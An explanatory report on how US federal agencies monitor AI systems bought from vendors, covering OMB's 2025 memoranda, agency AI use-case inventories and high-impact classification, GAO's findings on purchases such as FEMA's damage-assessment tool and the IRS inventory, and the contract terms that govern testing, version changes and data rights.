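# How public agencies monitor AI systems after buying them

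## What monitoring a purchased AI system involves

Monitoring a purchased AI system means checking, after the contract is signed, that the system still performs well and does not harm the people it affects. Public agencies buy most of their AI from companies, which usually keep the model (the trained program that turns inputs into outputs). The company may run the model on its own machines and change it while the agency is using it, but the agency is still responsible for the resulting decisions.

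An AI system that works at launch can become less reliable as its inputs or setting move away from the data it was trained on, a problem engineers call drift. In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), studied 13 federal AI purchases. The report describes a system that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought to estimate from aerial images how badly a disaster has damaged buildings. FEMA staff found that the model struggled to tell one type of dwelling from another, and they expected accuracy problems on images from regions not covered by its training data. The vendor can also replace the model behind a service, known as a version change, which may leave the agency using a model it never tested.

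### What the agency buys and what the vendor keeps

Most of the contracts GAO examined were for services, and most of the software licences in them covered software that the vendor runs and the agency uses over the internet. With a chatbot, for example, an employee's question goes to the vendor's servers, which send back an answer. The vendor keeps the model, its weights (the numbers inside the model that determine its outputs) and the training data, and decides when to update the model. The agency has its questions, the answers, and any documents the vendor agrees to supply.

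*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) is guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) on buying large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. OMB notes that agencies commonly get these models through resellers, integrators or platform operators, in which case what an agency can learn about a model depends on how far the original developer will cooperate. OMB also advises agencies, where practicable, not to compel vendors to disclose model weights.

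An agency can also get AI as a feature of software it bought for another purpose. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of the whole government, acquired a program for tracking the maintenance of buildings and equipment, and the vendor included a customer-service chatbot that GSA had not asked for. In such purchases, the vendor decides whether the product contains AI, and the contract may have no terms about AI because nobody set out to buy it. The vendor may not hold the model itself if it rents one from a developer. OMB's purchasing rules for AI do not cover common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that suggests text.

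An agency has the most room to ask for access when a system is custom-built. After reviewing existing products, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hired a company to develop software that would search veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thinking. VA dropped the system in January 2023, before it went into production, because officials judged that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. Even when an agency pays for development, the vendor may keep the source code, weights or training records, because the government's rights under federal procurement rules depend on who funded the work and how the vendor developed it. A "custom" system may also be a general commercial model that the vendor has adjusted for one agency, in which case someone else owns the underlying model.

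Real purchases mix these forms. GSA runs a platform called USAi that gives federal employees a choice of several companies' chat models. Agencies get USAi as a service from GSA, which gets the models as services from vendors.

### Three jobs called monitoring

Officials use "monitoring" for at least three jobs, and an agency can do two of them well without knowing much about whether its AI works.

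Security monitoring protects an IT system by tracking who logs in, where data goes and whether an intruder has got in. Before a system goes live, an official must formally accept its security risk, a decision known as an authorization to operate, and security staff keep watching the system afterwards. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which sets the main federal rules on using AI, describes in a footnote a separate process for accepting the risk of an AI use, which does not replace the security authorization. The separation makes sense because a secure tool can still wrongly flag honest benefit claimants as fraudsters.

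To oversee a vendor's performance, the agency checks whether the company delivers what it sold. It compares the service with the contract, sometimes using a quality assurance surveillance plan, which sets out what officials will measure and how. A weak contract limits this oversight. Maven, a Defense Department program that uses AI to find potential targets in geospatial imagery, began without well-defined requirements, and its officials told GAO that they could not hold vendors to weekly deliverables as a result. Similarly, a FEMA team that used generative AI to help draft local disaster plans bought it through an existing contract to meet deadlines, and then had no way to require the vendor to carry out testing after the award.

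Monitoring outputs and effects means checking how often the AI is wrong, whether it is getting worse, and whether its errors fall harder on some people than on others. Federal rules call this "ongoing monitoring". Its methods are the least settled of any monitoring job. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards laboratory, ran three workshops in 2025 on monitoring AI after deployment, and NIST (2026) records repeated calls for more guidance. NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist because AI services are too varied and complex.

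These duties partly overlap. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the companion rules on buying AI, lists security authorization and contract oversight as separate duties, but it counts watching for new risks to privacy, civil rights and civil liberties as part of contract oversight.

### Who does what

The program office is the part of the agency that uses the system in its work, such as paying claims or screening travellers. Its staff see the outputs every day, so they are likely to notice errors first. OMB also encourages agencies to let the officials accountable for a program's results accept the risk of its AI.

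The contracting officer signs the contract and has the authority to change it. If the program office wants a test the contract does not provide for, it has to go through the contracting officer and probably has to pay for the test. There may be no one in either office who can evaluate a model. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed said they had limited access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers.

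The 2025 rules required every agency head to appoint a chief AI officer, a senior official who may also hold another post. This officer keeps the agency's list of AI uses, sets up the processes for monitoring the riskiest of them, and oversees compliance. The officer is also supposed to promote AI. MeriTalk, a federal technology news outlet, quoted an April 2025 fact sheet that recast these officers as "change agents and AI advocates". They can also grant waivers, written decisions that set aside a required safeguard for one system. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reported that the Department of Homeland Security had gone further and let its chief AI officer waive any requirement in the department's own AI directive, including its bans on certain uses, as long as the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. Critics told Wilkinson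 that this allows the department to switch off its own rules.

The chief information officer runs the agency's IT and usually its security process. Under OMB's *Reinforcing Transparency Accountability and Oversight of Federal Technology* (2026), these officers also report approved technology contracts to OMB. The reports are useful for tracking what the agency has bought, but much less useful for judging how well the technology works.

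The inspector general is an independent auditor and investigator inside the agency. Inspectors general check, usually some time later, whether the officials who run or approve AI systems have followed the rules.

Three bodies work across the whole government. OMB writes the rules and collects agencies' reports on how they are following them. GSA negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from, so the terms it accepts can determine what many of them may check. In August 2025 it reported government-wide agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GAO audits agencies on behalf of Congress and makes recommendations, which agencies can accept or decline. Its 2026 study of AI purchases made four recommendations, all asking agencies to collect lessons from their purchases systematically, and all four agencies agreed.

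### The OMB memoranda of April 2025

OMB issued both sets of rules, M-25-22 and M-25-21, on 3 April 2025. M-25-22 covers buying AI and is meant to help agencies do so responsibly by keeping vendors in competition, tracking performance and risk, and bringing staff with different expertise into each purchase. M-25-21 covers using AI, whether an agency bought it or built it, and contains the duty to monitor.

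The pair replaced two Biden-era memoranda, M-24-10 on use and M-24-18 on purchasing. The law firm Hunton describes the new versions as more favourable to rapid adoption, but they keep the basic design of extra safeguards for the riskiest uses.

Neither memorandum seems to have changed since. The White House list of OMB memoranda, which ran to late June 2026 when last checked, has no title indicating that either one was amended or replaced. The December 2025 guidance on language models, which OMB says "complements" M-25-22, adds contract requirements. Agencies were still working from M-25-21 in the second half of 2026. Alder (2026) described in FedScoop how the Office of Personnel Management interpreted M-25-21's categories for federal hiring in August, and Homeland Security's revised directive follows the memorandum on matters such as sharing code. Newer documents may use the administration's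 term "Super Intelligence" where the memoranda use "AI".

The strictest part of M-25-21 applies only to high-impact AI. OMB defines this as AI whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on:

- privacy, civil rights or civil liberties
- people's ability to get education, housing, insurance, credit, jobs and similar benefits
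- people's ability to get essential government services or resources
- people's health and safety
- public safety or critical infrastructure
- strategic assets, such as classified and other sensitive information

A use can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. The meaning of "a principal basis" is disputed, and agencies have read the phrase narrowly. The label applies to a use case, meaning one particular use of AI for one agency purpose, so the same product can be high-impact in one office but not in another. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

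For each high-impact use an agency must follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks. (An agency without access to the model must find another way to test it.)
2. Complete an AI impact assessment, a written record of the purpose, data, likely effects and costs, with an independent review from inside the agency and the signature of the person who accepts the risk.
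3. Monitor the system continually for performance and possible harm.
4. Train and assess the people who operate it, so that they can interpret its output and act on it.
5. Provide human oversight, intervention and accountability suited to the use, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate, and use it in decisions about the system.

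The third practice is the duty to monitor. Agencies must test their AI uses and have people review them periodically, "where feasible", to find adverse impacts on the performance and security of the AI, including any that may break privacy, civil rights or civil liberties law. The monitoring must be designed to detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system after deployment, and changes to the context of use or the associated data. Agencies must reduce the problems they find, keep proper documentation and, where possible, make the evaluation traceable and transparent.

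OMB does not define "feasible" or set an interval for the periodic review. An agency whose vendor allows little testing could argue that more is not feasible, and nothing in the memorandum clearly rules that out. As written, though, the feasibility exception covers the testing and the human review but not the sentence about what monitoring must detect. On a strict reading, then, an agency that cannot test a vendor's model thoroughly still needs some way to notice that the model has changed. If the service runs on the vendor's computers, the agency can learn of a change mainly by being told by the vendor or by repeating its own checks and getting different results.

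The agency must also explain in its impact assessment how it will reassess the system after a "significant modification." OMB uses this term for an update, or a change in how the agency uses the system, that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. A vendor's new model version could easily qualify, but the agency can reassess the system only if it knows about the new version.

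In M-25-21, OMB gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put the seven practices in place for their high-impact uses, and told them to be ready to report on this when asked. An agency must safely stop any high-impact use that does not comply. The memo does not require agencies to publish the results of their monitoring.

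## Finding the systems and deciding which must be monitored

Agencies must apply the seven minimum practices, including monitoring, only to AI uses that their officials have listed and classed as high-impact. For other purchased AI, OMB encourages continued testing and monitoring where practicable.

### What goes into the inventory

President Trump ordered federal agencies to list their AI uses in December 2020, and Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gives the instructions for the most recent round. Agencies had to send their lists to OMB by 22 December 2025 and publish them by 28 January 2026.

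By default, an agency describes each use separately. It must include uses in development or being bought, pilots, uses in full operation, and uses it has retired since the previous inventory. This applies whether the AI is a separate product or part of other software, and whether a company or the agency's own staff built it. OMB told agencies to include a use if they were unsure whether it belonged.

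There is an exception for 20 everyday uses, which an agency may certify together:

- scheduling internal meetings and reminders, logging time spent on tasks, transcribing or summarizing virtual meetings and interviews, and sorting incoming email
- writing first drafts, improving written text, using AI tools in word processors, summarizing long reports, editing images and video, managing social media posts, and turning data into charts
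- generating code, managing security controls, sorting help-desk tickets, searching agency information, and unlocking phones by face recognition
- cataloguing items in a storeroom, selecting news articles, planning routes, and booking travel

The agency must still describe any of these uses individually if it is high-impact, but the public learns little about the rest. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* includes a bulk list with estimated licence counts for each category. These counts show roughly how many employees can use each kind of tool, but not what they use it for.

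The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not submit AI inventories. Other agencies leave out AI in national security systems, as well as basic and applied research, unless the research is meant to produce a tool for the agency, the AI already significantly influences decisions about individuals, or the agency has agreed to deploy it.

An agency may also report a use to OMB but withhold it from the public, for example under the exemptions in freedom-of-information law. The agency should withhold only the details that need protection. OMB barred agencies from withholding a use to hide inefficiency or lawbreaking, or to avoid embarrassment.

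Two fields in an individual entry are especially useful for purchased systems. One records whether the agency bought the system, had it developed under contract or built it in-house, and has space for the vendor's name. The other records whether the use has an authorization to operate, and for which IT system. When both are filled in, an official investigating a fault can find the company and the security file. OMB did not ask for the contract number, the name or version of the model, or the date of the vendor's last update, so officials can't use the inventory to spot a version change.

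### The 2025 totals

According to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, the combined inventory has 3,611 individual uses from 56 agencies. Agencies classed 445 as high-impact, including 215 at Veterans Affairs. Other analysts count 41 agencies. The difference may come from agencies that submitted something other than individual entries, such as a bulk certification, but none of the sources explains it.

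By no means all of the 3,611 are in operation. AI Analytics, in *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tally of OMB's file by a website that publishes data registers, counted 1,040 deployed uses, 440 pilots, 1,479 uses not yet deployed and 314 retired ones. The remainder give no stage. The share that agencies class as high-impact varies enormously:

| Agency | Reported uses | High-impact uses |
|---|---|---|
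| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 |
| NASA | 425 | 1 |
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 |
| Energy | 340 | 29 |
| Justice | 314 | 114 |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 |
| Social Security Administration | 33 | 9 |

Published growth figures differ because the 2024 inventory has two totals. Government Executive reported a 105% rise from 1,757 uses. That base matches the early count of more than 1,700 uses from 37 agencies that Martorana (2025), then federal chief information officer, gave in *AI in Action* in mid-January 2025. Late submissions raised the total in OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* to 2,133 uses from 41 agencies by 23 January. The rise from that total is 69%, hence the "nearly 70%" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The later total is the better base because it includes more of the agencies that reported in 2025.

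Even the 69% rise probably overstates the growth in agencies' use of AI. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had started to include research uses it had previously left out. She did not say that its actual use had changed much. Without NASA in either year, the rise is about 51%.

The exact number of uses that agencies bought from vendors is unknown because most entries leave the question blank. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank Brookings, found just over 1,600 entries with an answer. Contractors had developed about 63% of these (roughly 1,000 uses), alone or with agency staff. Among deployed uses, the figure was 72%. The blank entries may well include more purchased systems.

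The gaps are worse among the riskiest uses. AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it* lists only 115 of the 445 high-impact uses with any entry for the vendor's name. Agencies marked 75 of those as purchased from a vendor and 35 as a mixture of contracted and in-house work. Some entries don't identify a vendor. The FBI entered "AI Service Provider" for three licence-plate readers, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) entered "Law Enforcement Sensitive" for several face-recognition uses. The Department of Energy entered Python, a programming language, for one environmental monitoring system.

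Systems are also hard to follow from one year to the next. OMB considers a unique identifier for each use important but lets agencies remove it from their public lists. Brookings had to match the 2024 and 2025 entries by agency and name, and could match only about 1,000 of them.

### How purchased AI goes unrecorded

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, is an example of how contracted AI can be left out of an inventory even where officials have put some effort into making one. GAO's report *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined the agency's internal list as of June 2025, which had 126 active uses. About 80% of them involved some contracting. The public could expect to see fewer than half of the 126, because the IRS considered 65 either too sensitive to publish or exempt research.

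GAO found that the list left out several AI tools that the IRS's criminal investigators use to gather online information for building cases. Officials said these were contracted tools. The list also left out the AI used by ID.me, a company that the IRS pays to verify taxpayers' identities, partly with biometrics. The officials responsible for that contract told GAO they had not known ID.me was using AI. The IRS has since started adding entries for it.

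The investigators left uses out of the inventory for a different reason. They knew the IRS had a process for governing AI, but not that it applied to contracted tools. The agency's 2025 policy did not explicitly mention such tools. The investigators also found OMB's 2024 instructions unclear about commercial products, and they worried about revealing their methods outside law enforcement. They told GAO that the 2025 instructions were clearer and that they planned to submit seven more uses. GAO suggested a brief entry in the main inventory, with the sensitive details in a separate list.

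The IRS's buying office had not searched its existing contracts for AI as of May 2025, and thousands of contract documents remained unexamined. Officials pointed out that a search for "AI" would miss some purchases, because contracts often describe the result the agency wants, not the technology. However, an official who had tried a keyword search thought it was feasible. The IRS already had contract-management software that could search the full text of documents using AI. (That software was in the inventory.)

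Staff cuts made the record harder to maintain. The team responsible for AI governance lost more than three-quarters of its staff in 2025 and stopped reviewing the quality of entries. The buying office lost over 40% of its staff in May and June, and officials elsewhere in the IRS said those employees took knowledge of existing contracts with them. GAO found that 62 entries had at least one quality problem. In February 2026 the IRS published a new policy that specifies when its rules cover AI from outside suppliers.

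One disputed entry covered a model that the IRS had built to choose tax returns for research audits. Two other units then adopted it to choose returns for audits based on the risk of noncompliance. The IRS kept all three uses in one entry, arguing that they had a similar goal. GAO wanted separate entries so that the agency could weigh the risks in each setting and decide whether each use was high-impact. GAO seems right, because a model can work well for sampling returns and badly for singling out taxpayers, and a combined entry gives nobody a reason to check how well it works for each use.

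The Small Business Administration (SBA), which supports small firms with loans and contracting help, had no public AI inventory until March 2026. Hansen (2026) reported in MeriTalk that the agency published none from 2021 through 2024, partly because officials believed they had no AI that qualified. They had at least one such system, a machine-learning tool that the SBA had deployed against fraud in pandemic loan programs by 2021, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. The article also reports that the SBA had an internal list of 21 uses in 2024 that it never published.

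SBA officials could not tell GAO exactly why, but they cited poor documentation and staff turnover. In its report on the agency, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GAO recommended written procedures that make specific people responsible for the inventory, and the SBA agreed. Officials said that all 21 uses on the 2024 list were retired, paused or never deployed. The SBA's first public inventory contained seven uses, all in early development.

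Agencies also receive AI they didn't ask for, like the chatbot in GSA's maintenance software. According to GAO, vendor-led purchases give agencies new capabilities sooner, but carry a greater risk of unexpected costs and drift if the contract has no AI terms. These purchases are also easy to miss in an inventory, because there was no request for AI to prompt someone to add an entry.

Some agencies use AI that another public body bought. According to ICE's inventory entry for Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app, the vendor, NEC, works for Customs and Border Protection and has no direct contract with ICE. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives reported using ShotSpotter, which detects gunshots, through state and local systems. Both uses are in the inventory, but an agency without its own contract has no terms to enforce if the vendor refuses a test.

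### The high-impact test

Once officials have found a use of AI, they must decide whether its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects rights or safety. OMB does not define the phrase. Since it says "a" and not "the", a decision can presumably have several principal bases, and the AI need not outweigh everything else the official considered. But OMB also notes that AI can be part of a decision process in a sensitive area without being a principal basis for the decision.

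To help with the judgment, OMB lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. They include:

- medical diagnosis, treatment and risk assessment
- decisions on federal benefits, including eligibility and the detection of fraud
- hiring, pay, discipline and dismissal of federal employees
- identifying suspects, face recognition and risk assessments of individuals in law enforcement
- risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking to enter or stay in the country
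- safety-critical functions of infrastructure, and vehicles or robots that could seriously injure people
- translation that directly informs an agency decision

An agency can rebut the presumption by having an appropriate official notify the chief AI officer in writing that the use does not meet the definition. The chief AI officer must give the notice to OMB on request and can revisit the determination at any time. M-25-21 also calls for a public summary of each determination, with the reasons. OMB's 2025 reporting instructions explain how to publish summaries of waivers but do not mention summaries of determinations.

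OMB's memorandum is unclear about when agencies must document a decision that a use is not high-impact. It introduces its list as categories in which AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision is presumed high-impact. Read literally, a tool that fails the principal-basis test never falls under the presumption, so the agency has nothing to document. Elsewhere, OMB asks for written documentation whenever an official concludes that a use in one of the categories is not high-impact, which is the more sensible reading. At least some agencies seem to have followed it, as the 2025 inventory labels 110 uses "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact".

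Valerie Wirtschafter, who did the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that many agencies justified this label by saying the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. She called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, thought the wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She would instead ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is easier to determine.

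The previous test covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Of the uses Brookings could match across the two years, 175 kept a high-risk label and 32 lost it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including machine learning that helps FBI field offices triage threats. More than half of the downgrades relied on the principal-basis wording. Eight other uses gained the label. FedScoop also found that several agencies changed their inventories around the April 2026 compliance deadline, and that some removed high-impact labels.

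Riskier uses fell from 16.5% of the inventory to 12.3%, but this overstates the overall shift, because their number rose from 351 to 445 and NASA's research entries account for some of the drop in the percentage. There is also a reasonable case for a narrow test of which systems must be monitored. Agencies have few people who can evaluate a model, and treating every drafting aid like a benefits decision would leave them less time for the systems that decide benefits.

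However, a narrow test can miss risks like those in threat triage. If software ranks a tip low and no agent ever reads it, there may be no decision that the ranking was a basis for. OMB recognizes this kind of risk, and its account of how AI causes harm includes systems that only inform a decision and systems that silently take no action. But it requires monitoring only for AI that passes the principal-basis test.

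### Pilots and waivers

An agency doesn't have to apply all seven minimum practices to a high-impact pilot if the pilot is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified it and tracks it centrally. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable and, where possible, give people who may interact with the AI enough notice to choose whether to take part. OMB sets no maximum length or number of participants, so the chief AI officer decides how long and how large a pilot can be. In the inventory, agencies have to answer the questions about safeguards only for fully deployed high-impact uses.

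The chief AI officer can waive one or more of the practices for a system only if following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical agency operations. The officer must make this finding in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system in its setting, and cannot delegate the decision. The agency must notify OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver. It must also certify every year that each waiver is still valid, reassess it if conditions change significantly, and publish a summary with the justification. If the agency withholds the use itself from the public, it must still publish how many uses have waivers and how many requirements it has waived for each.

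A waiver therefore requires more than a determination that the use is not high-impact. The determination requires no finding about risk or agency operations, no personal decision by the chief AI officer and no annual renewal, and it removes all seven practices at once. An agency that wants to avoid monitoring a borderline tool thus has good reason to argue that the tool's output is not a principal basis for a decision, rather than seek a waiver.

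### A borderline case: the caseworker's summary

Suppose a benefits agency buys a tool that summarizes a disability claimant's medical file in one page. A caseworker reads the summary and decides the claim, and can open the full file at any time.

Summarizing a long report is one of the 20 everyday uses that the agency can certify in bulk, unless the use is high-impact. Someone therefore has to examine how caseworkers use the summaries before the agency can choose how to report the tool. The agency may well miss this step if staff got the tool as part of an office software package.

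The decision clearly falls in a presumed category because it determines who receives a federal benefit, and the caseworker's involvement does not change that. Whether the summary is a principal basis for the decision depends on how caseworkers use it. If they use it to find the relevant records and then read those records, the agency has a fair argument that the records are the basis. If they decide most claims from the summary alone, it is plainly a principal basis, even though the tool makes no recommendation. Caseworkers would then have no reason to look for a diagnosis the summary left out, and would decide the claim without it.

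Agencies have differed on whether tools of this general kind are high-impact. Veterans Affairs lists a use called "Summarization of Clinical Data" as high-impact but decided not to class its chat tools that way. The Social Security Administration lists two assistants for staff who process benefits as high-impact, and names Microsoft and OpenAI as the vendors.

Caseworkers' habits can also change after the agency has classified a use. If claims pile up, caseworkers may stop opening the files, and a use that was not high-impact in January could be high-impact by June even though the software is the same. Such a change should count as a significant modification and trigger a reassessment if the use is already classed as high-impact, but no such duty applies to a use that officials have classed as not high-impact, and the chief AI officer would have to choose to reconsider the classification.

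The most direct evidence would be a log of how often caseworkers open the original records before deciding, compared over time and between offices. The agency could also give caseworkers test files in which the summary omits an important fact, and count how many caseworkers notice the omission. Both checks take little work compared with testing the model. But if the tool runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor may hold the usage logs, and the agency can count on getting them only if the contract provides for it.

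## Securing access in the contract

An agency's access to most of what it might want to monitor, such as caseworkers' usage logs, depends on the contract. The best time to ask for access is before the award, when several companies may be competing for the work and one may accept a testing clause to win. Afterwards the agency has one supplier, which can refuse to change the contract, and the agency's staff may already depend on the product.

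To show that a system has got worse, an agency needs test results from when the system was new. If it negotiates the right to test only in the second year, it can't get them.

### What each kind of access allows

Access to a vendor's system comes in several forms, and a contract can include any combination of them.

| Access | What the agency can monitor | What it still cannot see |
|---|---|---|
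| Outputs only | Errors that staff or the public notice, and accuracy on cases that staff check by hand | Errors in cases nobody checks, and whether the vendor has changed the model |
| Usage logs | How often staff use the tool, accept its answers or look at the original records | Whether the answers were right |
| Notice of version changes | When to test again, and which results belong to which version | Whether the new version is better or worse |
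| A right to test | Accuracy on the agency's own cases, differences between groups of people, and decline over time | Why the model fails, and how it handles cases unlike those in the test |
| Documentation of data and training | Places and people the training data covered poorly, where faults are more likely | How the system performs at this agency, and whether the documents are accurate and current |
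| The model itself | Anything the agency has the skill to test, on a copy the vendor cannot change | The training data, unless the vendor also supplies it |

For most purchases, a right to test the system, notice of version changes and usage logs would probably let an agency detect most of what OMB asks it to. Officials could measure the system, know when to measure it again and see how people use it. A copy of the model adds less than one might expect, because even specialists find the weights hard to interpret and few agencies have the staff to try. A copy is most useful when the agency must keep using a version that the vendor wants to retire.

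One kind of access can sometimes substitute for another. Regular tests can reveal an unannounced version change, although a drop in the score on a small test may be due to chance. Documentation is a poor substitute for testing, but it can help the agency decide where to test. For example, if FEMA knew which regions its damage-assessment vendor's training images came from, it could check the results from other regions first.

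### The terms in OMB's purchasing rules

In M-25-22, OMB lists terms that agencies must include in AI contracts "where applicable". The most important one for monitoring gives the agency the ability to evaluate the system's performance, risks and effectiveness regularly. OMB suggests doing this quarterly or twice a year, depending on the program. Four further rules support it:

- The agency must use test data that it has defined itself. The data should resemble what the system handles in real use, and the vendor should not have access to them.
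- The vendor must give the agency the access and time it needs to finish an independent evaluation.
- The agency may let the vendor run the tests instead, but must supervise closely and obtain enough detail for someone else to verify or reproduce the results, if practicable.
- The contract must describe the vendor's own testing procedures, and must not stop officials from sharing the methods or results internally.

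To stop a vendor from tuning its system to the test, an agency can use a held-out test set, which is a set of test cases with known answers that the agency keeps from the vendor. But if the system runs on the vendor's servers, every test question passes through them. The agency can still withhold the correct answers, but it needs the contract to prohibit the vendor from storing the questions or training on them, and it may have to replace the questions from time to time.

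OMB is much less firm about version changes. It encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the vendor deploys it, and that the vendor return to the old version if the new one falls short. It also tells agencies to "consider, where relevant" requiring notice before a vendor adds new AI enhancements, features or components. A replacement model is arguably a new component, but a vendor could argue that the product's features haven't changed. Yet M-25-21 requires agencies to monitor high-impact AI for changes to the system. An agency can therefore sign a contract that satisfies M-25-22 but doesn't require the vendor to warn it of changes it must detect under M-25-21.

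The rules on data and intellectual property are stricter. Contracts must state who owns what, and must permanently bar vendors from using the agency's non-public inputs and results to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. Vendors may collect and keep agency information only where the contract's purposes reasonably require it. OMB also wants agencies' procedures to ensure that the components needed to operate and monitor a system stay available for as long as the agency needs them. This could matter after a dispute, when officials want to examine decisions that a discontinued system influenced.

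Portability means being able to move data, and sometimes a model, to another supplier. OMB requires terms that guard against dependence on one vendor, such as knowledge transfer, rights to code and models produced under the contract, and transparent licensing and pricing. Portability helps with monitoring indirectly. An agency that can leave has some leverage over a vendor that ignores a bad test result. An agency that can export its past questions and answers can also run the questions through a competitor's model and compare the answers.

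When an agency expects a high-impact use, it should say so in its solicitation if practicable, and it must tell vendors what documentation they will have to provide. OMB's example is enough descriptive information to complete the AI impact assessment. The contract must ensure compliance with the minimum practices in M-25-21. A footnote in M-25-22 describes high-impact AI as "the primary basis" for a decision, which is narrower than "a principal basis" in M-25-21. A contracting officer who relied on the footnote could decide that a tool was not high-impact and ask the vendor for less. But the footnote cites M-25-21 as the source of the definition, so the broader wording should prevail.

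### Which contracts the rules cover

M-25-22 applies to contracts that result from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to existing contracts when an agency exercises an option to renew or extend them after that date. An agency that signed a contract with yearly options in the summer of 2025 should therefore have to make it comply at the first renewal. A contract signed in November 2025 from an August solicitation is also not covered until renewal. If a contract runs for several years without an option, the old terms can last until it ends.

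OMB doesn't tell agencies to reopen older contracts before then. But M-25-21 makes no exception for these contracts, so agencies had to have the seven practices in place for high-impact uses by 3 April 2026. An agency with an old contract could negotiate a change, rely only on checking outputs, seek a waiver or stop using the system.

M-25-22 does not cover several kinds of purchase, including AI for national security systems, purchases by the intelligence agencies and most AI bought for research. The exception for common commercial products depends on whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI. A word processor that corrects grammar probably qualifies, but one that people use mainly for its AI probably does not. Officials therefore have to decide when an ordinary product has enough AI for the rules to apply, and they may have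 to decide again after each update.

### What GAO found in earlier contracts

GAO's April 2026 study shows what monitoring looks like without such terms. It covered 13 purchases by four agencies (the Defense Department, Homeland Security, GSA and Veterans Affairs), involving 44 contracts and agreements. The agencies awarded all 44 between September 2018 and February 2025, before M-25-22 existed, so the study can't show whether the new rules work. GAO chose the purchases for variety, so its findings may not hold for other federal AI contracts.

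Officials at these four agencies and at the Commerce Department named the same six difficulties: finding experts, securing rights to data and intellectual property, working through slow purchasing procedures, defining requirements and contract terms, testing, and understanding prices. Most of these difficulties affect monitoring. Staff at a Veterans Affairs program that helps process benefit claims said the department's standard AI contract language was outdated and its security terms were too weak for veterans' information. They wanted standard government-wide wording.

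FEMA bought Planning Assistance for Resilient Communities, its tool for drafting disaster plans, through one of GSA's existing schedules. That limited the AI terms officials could include, so FEMA had no right to post-award testing. Staff could still read and correct the drafts, but they could not make the vendor check whether the drafts were improving.

FEMA did not obtain certain data rights when it awarded the contract for the damage-assessment tool, so officials could not share the model's outputs with other federal agencies or with states. They told GAO that sharing would be important for disaster recovery. It would also have helped with monitoring, because state officials who visit damaged buildings are well placed to notice when the model is wrong.

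FEMA staff told this vendor about the model's weaknesses with types of dwelling and unfamiliar regions, but did not record what they said. GAO pointed out that FEMA had recently retained the vendor for another 12 months of disaster work, and that other FEMA staff using the contract might not learn how reliable the system was. FEMA already had this information and only needed to write it down, so a better contract would not have solved the problem.

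Homeland Security officials told GAO in February 2026 that both tools had been retired. GAO does not give reasons or explain how the damage tool's retirement fits with the extension of its vendor's contract.

Maven, the Defense Department's targeting program, began without well-defined requirements because the department wanted new capabilities quickly. Officials have since added more specific terms on data ownership and AI performance, and are adding metrics before they award follow-on contracts. They also tested several vendors' products through relatively small contracts before making larger commitments.

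Maven's managers had resources that FEMA's did not, including teams of computer scientists, engineers and test specialists, and a series of contracts in which they could correct mistakes. Even so, they found data rights difficult. After a two-day meeting with lawyers and contracting staff to work out what rights they needed, they still wanted more training on the clauses.

Officials at all four selected agencies told GAO that they had to work out for themselves how to buy AI. OMB has told GSA to build an online repository where agencies can share contract language, but the four agencies' policies did not require staff to collect the lessons GAO wants them to share. Veterans Affairs, for instance, recorded none when it dropped its suicide-risk software. Homeland Security planned to change its guidance by July 2026.

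### Buying quickly through GSA

FEMA bought its planning tool through GSA's Federal Supply Schedule, a catalogue of products from vendors GSA has already approved, at prices it has already negotiated. An agency places an order instead of running its own competition. Senior Veterans Affairs officials told GAO that an ordinary federal contract can take two years to award, by which time an AI product may be out of date. OMB told agencies in July 2025 to buy more through GSA, and new federal purchasing rules generally favour commercial products and existing contracts.

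These faster routes can narrow the agency's rights because someone else has already settled most of the terms for buyers in general. *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, an alert from the law firm Wiley (2026), notes that schedule contracts typically include the vendor's standard commercial licence. A company writes that licence for all its customers, so it has little reason to offer each of them a held-out test or the option of returning to an older version.

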